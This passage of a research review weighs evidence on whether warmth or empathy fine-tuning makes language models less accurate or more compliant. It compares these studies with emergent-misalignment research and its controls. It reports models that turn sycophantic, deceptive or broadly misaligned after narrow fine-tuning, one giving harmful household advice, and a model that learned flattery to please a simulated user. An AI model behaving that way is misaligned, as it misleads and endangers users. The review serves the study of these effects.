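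The last two columns of the table use the same user messages but differ in the warmth of the responses. With warmer responses, compliance rose by 24 pp in SmolLM3 and by 5 to 6 pp in Llama and Qwen, but fell by 6 pp in Mistral. Warmth may therefore still reduce safety, though most of the average increase comes from SmolLM3. The experiment has no condition with both the original users and the original responses, so it can't show how much the disagreeable users helped.

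The scoring also raises doubt because it counted any response to the direct requests as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model that apologised warmly and then complied would have counted as safe. One of the paper's examples of a safe response apologises, claims not to understand a question about torture, and offers to help if the user explains further.

All these results concern safety. The study's only measure of factual accuracy was MMLU, on which all four models scored slightly lower, and it didn't test whether a model agrees with a user's false belief.

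### What the cosine measures

Cheung and Yang also looked for the link between warmth and compliance inside the models. They ran two contrasting sets of text through each model and subtracted the average activations h, then scaled the result to length 1:

v = (mean h₊ − mean h₋) / ‖mean h₊ − mean h₋‖

For warmth, the contrast was between 100 exchanges offering emotional support and 100 neutral ones. For compliance, it was between 100 harmful requests that Llama had fulfilled and 54 that it had refused. The cosine of the angle between two directions of length 1 is their dot product:

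cos θ = v(warmth) · v(compliance)

The table gives its average size, ignoring the sign, across the middle range of each model's layers:

| Model | Original | Generic warmth | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

The full method gave the lowest value in three of the four models, which Cheung and Yang treat as exploratory support for their explanation. In those three models, the differences from generic warmth training are tiny. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude, so 0.029 and 0.026 are both close to zero.

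Generic warmth training also lowered the cosine in every model, although on their account it should strengthen the link and so raise it. In Qwen and SmolLM3, compliance with direct harmful requests rose at the same time, when it should have fallen if a smaller cosine meant a safer model.

The directions are uncertain. The supportive and neutral exchanges were about different topics, so the "warmth" direction may partly represent emotional subject matter. The compliance direction relied on Llama's behaviour even when the researchers applied it to other models. A cosine is also only a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether moving a model's activations along one direction changes the other trait.

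Ogasawara and colleagues did run such a test for warmth and sycophancy. They found that the two directions overlapped, so they removed the shared part from the warmth direction w:

w′ = w − (w · s)s

Here s is the sycophancy direction, scaled to length 1, and w′ is perpendicular to it. Steering the model away from sycophancy still made it less warm, and adding w′ at the same time did not fully make up for the lost warmth. The two traits therefore seem to overlap in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

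This is better evidence of an internal link than the cosines, because it comes from changing the model's activations and observing the effect. It fits the trait-conflict hypothesis, but it shows that suppressing sycophancy reduces warmth, not that adding warmth creates sycophancy. Steering is also imprecise, and training on text that combines warmth with disagreement might separate the traits where steering can't.

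### Rewarding empathy

Reinforcement learning can also make a model warmer. The model writes its own responses, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained on their own outputs could match the performance of SFT models on a new task while staying closer to the original model. Training this way should therefore reduce the general damage from fine-tuning and make any effect of warmth easier to see.

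Shi and colleagues tried it once, on Qwen2.5-7B, with 3,000 prompts from emotional conversations. A judge model scored how well each response understood the user (a), expressed warmth (b) and met the user's unspoken needs (c), and the main reward was the harmonic mean of the three:

R = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A response that did badly on one of the three parts got a low reward even if the other two were strong. Smaller terms in the reward discouraged excessive length and favored general quality, including the judge's impression of accuracy, though the judge had no reference answers.

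Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Scores fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 26% to 20% on MASK, didn't change on GSM8K or TruthfulQA, and rose by 2 percentage points on MedQA.

The six-point drop on TriviaQA is about 30 of its 500 questions and only just exceeds the margin of error of 5.8 pp. The drop on MASK is 7 or 8 of 125 questions, which is within the margin of error of 10 pp. These were also the two largest drops among 11 tests, and the largest of many noisy changes tend to look bigger than they are. Exact-match scoring could also have added to the drop on TriviaQA. The run neither shows nor rules out that rewarding empathy makes a model less accurate or less honest.

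The experiment had no neutral control, such as a second run on the same prompts with the same reward terms for quality and length but no reward for empathy.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent obtained a much larger gain from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. In *RLVER*, they trained it in conversations with a simulated user who has a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. The simulator updates the user's emotional state after each reply, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the final score determines the reward. The best version raised the model's score on a benchmark of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2.

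Its other abilities barely changed. It scored 76.6% on a mathematics test, down from 77.8%, and 68.6% on a test of following instructions, down from 70.4%. Its coding score rose from 26.7% to 28.0%. The mathematics test has 500 problems, so a change of about 5 percentage points could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a model can become far more empathetic without a large loss of reasoning ability. It is less relevant to the dispute over warmth, because Wang and colleagues tested neither factual recall nor honesty. They rewarded the model for improving the simulated user's mood, which flattery might also do, and the model used more praise as training went on. The same simulator, run on DeepSeek-V3, supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores, so some of the gain may reflect skill at pleasing that simulator.

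### Methods that reduce the damage

Researchers have developed several ways to limit forgetting, mostly for training that teaches new facts or skills. These methods could help separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning in general. If a method prevents most of the damage that any fine-tuning would cause, and the model still becomes warm, any remaining loss of accuracy is more likely to come from warmth.

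#### Penalising drift

One approach adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs:

loss = SFT loss + λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

A larger λ keeps the fine-tuned model π closer to the original π₀. Kaplan and colleagues used this kind of penalty, which they call self-distillation, while teaching models new facts. Accuracy on other facts ended at 91%, compared with 78–84% for methods that restrict changes to the weights, and the model learned about as many new facts.

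They also tried the penalty on ordinary instruction data. Standard training on this data had lowered factual accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but training with the penalty raised it by 3.1 points. Judges preferred the trained model's responses 52% of the time, up from 39% for the base model, so the penalty hadn't stopped the model from learning to follow instructions.

A penalty can also prevent learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained with one could still learn ordinary algebraic simplification, but not the three further levels of the task. A strong penalty would also suppress warmth along with the damage, because a warm model has to write differently from the original. A developer could apply the penalty only to factual questions and let the model's tone change elsewhere, but the model would then probably be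 warm only some of the time.

#### Mixing in ordinary data

Adding ordinary examples to the training set avoids that problem. In the same study of defences, ordinary data didn't block any level of the algebra task. In a separate reinforcement learning test, the model's accuracy rose from 66% before training to 91–94% with added data and 88% with a drift penalty.

Old training data may no longer be available to replay, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. Someone fine-tuning Llama, for example, doesn't have Meta's full training set. The experimenter who trained the emoji and compliment models used a small version of this method, adding 250 refusals to each dataset, but did not train a warm model without the refusals for comparison.

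#### Training on the model's own text

*RAFT* (2026) describes another method, in which the original model restates each reference answer in its own style before training. The method then filters and selects among the rewrites, with the aim of keeping the facts while making the text closer to what the model would naturally write.

For warmth training, this could defeat the purpose, because the model's natural style is what the developer wants to change. Context distillation fits better. The developer instructs the original model to answer warmly, then trains it on those answers without the instruction, so that it learns to be warm by default. Training should do less damage because the model wrote the answers itself. But the Oxford warmth prompt made some models less accurate even without training, and a model trained on answers written under that prompt would probably learn the errors too.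 The developer would need to check the answers for factual errors before training.

In *Retaining by Doing*, regenerating the training text as the model changed worked better than generating it once. Nobody seems to have tried this with warm answers.

#### A loving persona and a candid one

The closest test of warmth combined several of these methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B a range of personas, including a gentle "loving" one that validates the user's feelings and a candid "flourishing" one that tells hard truths.

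Training began with about ten statements describing each character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own plain ones. This stage included a penalty on drift. The smaller model then wrote 12,000 transcripts in its new character, reflecting on itself or talking to a copy of itself, and was trained on them.

These are the TruthfulQA scores before and after both stages:

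| Model | Original | Loving | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.9% | 45.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen | 54.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Gemma | 43.9% | 46.6% | 44.5% |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that neither persona notably reduced the models' abilities. Qwen's TruthfulQA score is an exception. It fell by 7 pp with the loving persona, about twice the margin of error, but it fell almost as much with the candid one, so warmth is an unlikely cause. In Llama and Gemma, the loving persona scored 2 to 3 pp higher than the candid one. On MMLU, the loving persona stayed within about 2 pp of the original models.

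The candid persona went through the same training, so it can serve as a control. Compared with it, the loving persona's net effect on TruthfulQA is close to zero or slightly favourable. The control isn't neutral, because the candid persona also includes concern for people's welfare and may have effects of its own. The test measured the probability the model assigned to each listed answer, so it couldn't show whether a loving model would soften a correction in conversation. Maiya and colleagues also trained no version without the drift penalty, so it's unclear whether the penalty protected the models' accuracy.

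## Controls used in studies of harmful personas

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model may have picked up a harmful persona from the examples, or the training may simply have damaged it. Warmth training raises the same question, but warmth studies have used only some of the controls researchers have devised to answer it.

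### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They released a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026.

The trained model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests and also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A GPT-4o judge classed 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had preregistered. The team excluded incoherent answers so that garbled text would not count as misaligned.

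Two controls address the possible causes:

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | The user's requests | The responses have no security flaws |
| Insecure code for teaching | The responses | The user asks for flawed code, for example for a class |

Neither control produced similar misalignment. The secure-code result shows that fine-tuning on thousands of coding examples wasn't enough to cause it. The teaching control used the same flawed code, so its length, vocabulary and errors can't explain the difference by themselves. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the training examples imply, because slipping a flaw into someone's program looks malicious in a way that supplying a flawed example on request does not.

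The referees disagreed about how much the teaching result shows. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, one calls it striking evidence that training strengthens the motives behind a response. Another objects that the teaching prompts may act as "strong contextual anchors". On this view, the model learns to write bad code when someone asks for it, and the test questions don't ask for it. The control would then prevent misalignment even if the model inferred nothing about anyone's intent.

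The same referee asked for a control with harmless code containing many sinister words. The team declined, replying that the insecure dataset did not contain the words "kill" or "exploit" and that the teaching control already used the same code. This seems a fair answer to the concern about vocabulary, but it does not address the objection about context.

The referee's request for controls on another experiment led to more useful results. The team had told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained a fresh copy on those sequences without the instruction. The copy gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions resembled the training format. After the review, the team trained more copies on sequences that GPT-4o wrote with no instruction or with an instruction to be helpful. These copies showed zero or near-zero misalignment. Because the same model wrote all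 the sequences, these controls come closer to a style-matched baseline than anything in the Oxford or INSAIT studies.

The teaching result may not hold for every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both versions of the code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the insecure version and 4.5–8.0% after the teaching version. The original model gave none in 400 answers. In this model, the teaching control produced misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure code did.

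### Harm from harmless data

Training on harmless, correct data can also produce bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, including ordinary code and correct mathematics. After only 5 to 10 training steps, the models became mildly incoherent and misaligned. When asked about a neighbour who kept walking on the lawn, one model trained on harmless Python functions suggested urinating there to assert dominance. That model gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8%.

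Several checks suggest that this was damage and not a learned persona:

- Misalignment rose together with incoherence. When the team considered only models with little incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.
- Flawed human data did only slightly more harm than the harmless data, and not consistently.
- A feature inside GPT-4o that the team calls the "toxic persona" was not very active. It was strongly active in models trained on deliberately bad advice.

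The team then had GPT-4o rewrite four of the datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were hard to notice, yet training on the rewritten text caused less incoherence and less misalignment. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that training on text closer to a model's own writing does less damage. It also supports the concern that rewriting gave INSAIT's warm models an advantage over the no-tone ones. That advantage may have been smaller in INSAIT's study, because ChatGPT had written the original responses and the trained models were not GPT-4o.

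The OpenAI study includes another test that warmth researchers could use. The team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. So little training on health advice is unlikely to have restored lost knowledge about other subjects, so the insecure code had probably changed the model's behaviour without erasing much of what it knew. Similarly, if a warm model regained its accuracy after a little neutral training on unrelated questions, the warmth training probably hadn't erased the facts.

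#### Crude answers and strange ones

In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Bostock (2025) tested whether odd but correct training text could lead a model to give harmful answers. He fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct answers about excrement. In one training example, the assistant is asked what might be on a pavement and replies "Dog poo". The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers on other subjects, such as advice to mix household cleaning products.

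Bostock later added a control trained on normal answers to the same questions, and this training did less harm. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, had suggested such a control, noting that harmless fine-tuning can produce 1–2% misalignment on these questions.

The two datasets also differed in how far they were from the model's usual writing. The training loss started at about 6 for the crude answers and 3 for the normal ones, and both ended near 1. If these are average losses per token, the starting perplexities were about 400 and 20. The loss fell further on the crude answers, so they probably changed the model more. Bostock acknowledged that this made the control questionable.

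A follow-up post, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), happens to provide a better control. It reworded the crude answers in mystical language, so that excrement on a pavement became "the same awareness that appears as the walker". The starting loss was even higher, at about 7, but the model did not become as misaligned, so distance from the model's normal text can't fully explain the effect. These experiments were small and informal, but no warmth study has made even a rough comparison between warm text and equally unusual text without warmth.

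*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) has a similar ambiguity. Training on unusual tastes caused misalignment, but according to a comment on Bostock's post, training on popular tastes did not. Popular tastes are both more conventional and closer to what the model would have written anyway, so either difference could explain the result.

### What a curve over training steps adds

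A single test after training shows how much two models differ, but not when the difference arose. Suppose that after 10 updates, a warm model and a neutral one both have error rates 4 percentage points (pp) above the original model's. After 50 updates, the warm model is 9 pp above the original and the neutral one is still 4 pp above. Testing only at the end gives a net warmth effect of 5 pp. Testing during training as well shows that the shared increase came first, and that stopping after 10 updates would have avoided the warm model's further 5 pp increase.

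Betley and colleagues plotted such curves for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, testing it every 10 steps and repeating the training with five random seeds. At first, the probabilities the model assigned to misaligned choices changed rapidly whether it was trained on secure or insecure code. The curves separated only after about 40 steps. Without the secure-code curve, the early change would have looked like the start of emergent misalignment.

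They doubted that stopping early would help much, because the model was still getting better at the coding task when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds each, scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings, and defined emergent misalignment as:

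alignment score(secure) − alignment score(insecure)

This subtracts any harm that training on code in general would do, just as the net warmth effect subtracts generic damage. The difference was significant in seven of the runs. In five of these (71%), the team found a checkpoint where the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the model had learned 75% and 87% of the task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. The average over all seven was 93%.

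Intermediate checkpoints were unavailable for GPT-4o, so the team cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This reduced misalignment by 76.5% while preserving 97.7% of the model's coding performance.

The method worked less well when the training data resembled the test. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and no checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. Warmth training may be more like this case than like training on insecure code, because the Oxford instructions required something close to agreement.

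"Safe" here also means only that Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant difference from the secure-code model. A small difference could remain, because steady capability scores don't prove that two models are equivalent.

#### Less training or a better trade-off?

Stopping early could reduce misalignment simply because the model has learned less of everything. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this with unsafe and sycophantic personas in five models. They compared how often a model showed the persona on the subject it had trained on (p_in) and on other subjects (p_out). Across different learning rates, training lengths and models, the results fell close to one line:

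Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. Training a model for less time moved it to a lower point on the same line.

This conflicts less with Schreiber and Goldstein's result than it seems to. On a line with β = 1 and α = −3, a model that shows the trained behaviour 99% of the time on the subject it was trained on would show it 25% of the time on other subjects. At 93%, the rate on other subjects would be only 6%. Learning the behaviour slightly less completely can therefore prevent most of the spread without changing the underlying relationship.

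Training only the last three layers of the model made unsafe behaviour spread less to new subjects for the same amount of learning. It made little difference for sycophancy, which appeared on new subjects about as often as on the trained one. Developers may therefore find it hard to confine sycophancy to, for example, emotional conversations by adjusting the training alone.

Warmth training could be plotted the same way, with warmth on one axis and errors on the other. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth over ten passes through the training data but reported accuracy only for the models saved after the second. Measuring accuracy after every pass, for both warm and cold models, would show whether errors began to rise along with warmth or kept rising after warmth had levelled off.

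### A matched control for almost every dataset

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, included controls in a benchmark called EMERGE. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless responses, using the same settings and random seed. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 items on subjects outside the training data.

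If r is the original model's rate of a behaviour and r′ the trained model's, the benchmark reports:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The controls' average shift was close to zero. The table shows results for the harmful models, averaged over the datasets. The first three columns of figures are values of Δ, and the last three are changes from the original model in percentage points.

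| Model | All behaviours | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Capability | Coherence | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.438 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.127 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.223 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.116 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
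| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.173 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.011 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Ministral's behaviour changed most, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so Domingues and colleagues warn that some of the change may be due to lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability, but its behaviour changed far less. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed a good deal while its ability hardly changed, which is better evidence for a change in persona.

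Capability tests can miss a loss of coherence. Qwen3-8B kept its capability scores, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. The benchmark scores behaviour only in coherent answers, so this model's behaviour scores come from a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set.

Deception rose in all eight models, though barely in Qwen3.8-27B, while sycophancy varied widely. A single misalignment rate therefore poorly describes what a model has learned. In a January 2026 post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews likewise found that the supposed evil persona appeared inconsistently across question types.

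The controls' near-zero results show that further training doesn't always make a model misbehave, but they don't settle whether warmth training itself makes models less accurate. The benchmark mostly measures harmful behaviour, and a model can lose trivia knowledge without becoming deceptive. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

### Removing the persona during training

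Unlike the controls described so far, which vary the data, Nadaf kept the data the same and intervened inside the model. To find a persona in the original Qwen model, Nadaf had it process the same responses twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Because the responses were identical, any differences in the activations had to come from the descriptions. A few directions, which together form a subspace, captured most of these differences.

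Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting this subspace from its activations at selected layers:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here h is the list of activations, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Deleting this subspace reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Deleting a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, at the same layers, left the rate at 27.5%.

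Removing part of a model's activations at every step could disrupt training in general, and a model that learns nothing from bad advice won't become misaligned. The random deletion rules out this explanation for the zero by showing that the procedure itself doesn't prevent learning.

The match is incomplete, however. A random subspace of a few dimensions, out of this model's 5,120, carries on average about a thousandth of the activity. The persona subspace may carry much more, so deleting it could be more disruptive for reasons unrelated to personas. Nadaf did not run a control matched on activity. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The deletion may therefore have blocked the bad advice itself as well as its spread to other subjects.

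The reverse test supports the persona explanation. Nadaf added the subspace to the original model without any fine-tuning, and misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4% while nearly all the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. Damage from fine-tuning therefore can't explain these misaligned answers, although all of this evidence comes from one model.

An equivalent experiment for warmth would delete a sycophancy subspace while training on warm responses and, as a control, delete a random subspace matched on both dimensions and activity. If the model became warm and stayed accurate, this would show that warmth can be trained without the errors. Ogasawara and colleagues' steering results suggest this could be difficult, because suppressing sycophancy also made their model less warm.

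### Which controls warmth studies lack

| Control | Harmful personas | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, harmless or neutral responses | Secure code, matched benign datasets | Cold and no-tone controls, and the unchanged answers in the emoji and compliment experiment |
| Same responses, different request | Insecure code for teaching | None |
| Equally unusual text without the persona | Mystical rewording, informally | None |
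| Tests throughout training, with a control | Secure and insecure code | Warmth only, without accuracy |
| Capability and refusals | Both, with coherence | Both in the Oxford study, but not for its cold models |
| Deletion of a subspace during training | Persona and random subspaces | None |
| Repeated training runs | Two to five seeds in some studies | One run per model in the Oxford and INSAIT studies |

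The teaching control would be easy to adapt to warmth training. Researchers could leave every warm response unchanged and add a request for a warm tone to the user's message. If a model trained this way stayed accurate when nobody asked for warmth, imitating warm text would not be harmful in itself. The researchers would also have to measure warmth, since the model might return to its usual tone without the request. The referee's objection about context would apply here too.

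The lack of repeated runs may matter most for the existing results. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, five of the 12 open models showed significant misalignment, but three of the five showed it with only one of the two seeds. One of those three was Llama-3.1-70B, with a difference of 0.99 points on a ten-point scale in one run and 2.06 in the other. The Oxford team trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama only once on each dataset.
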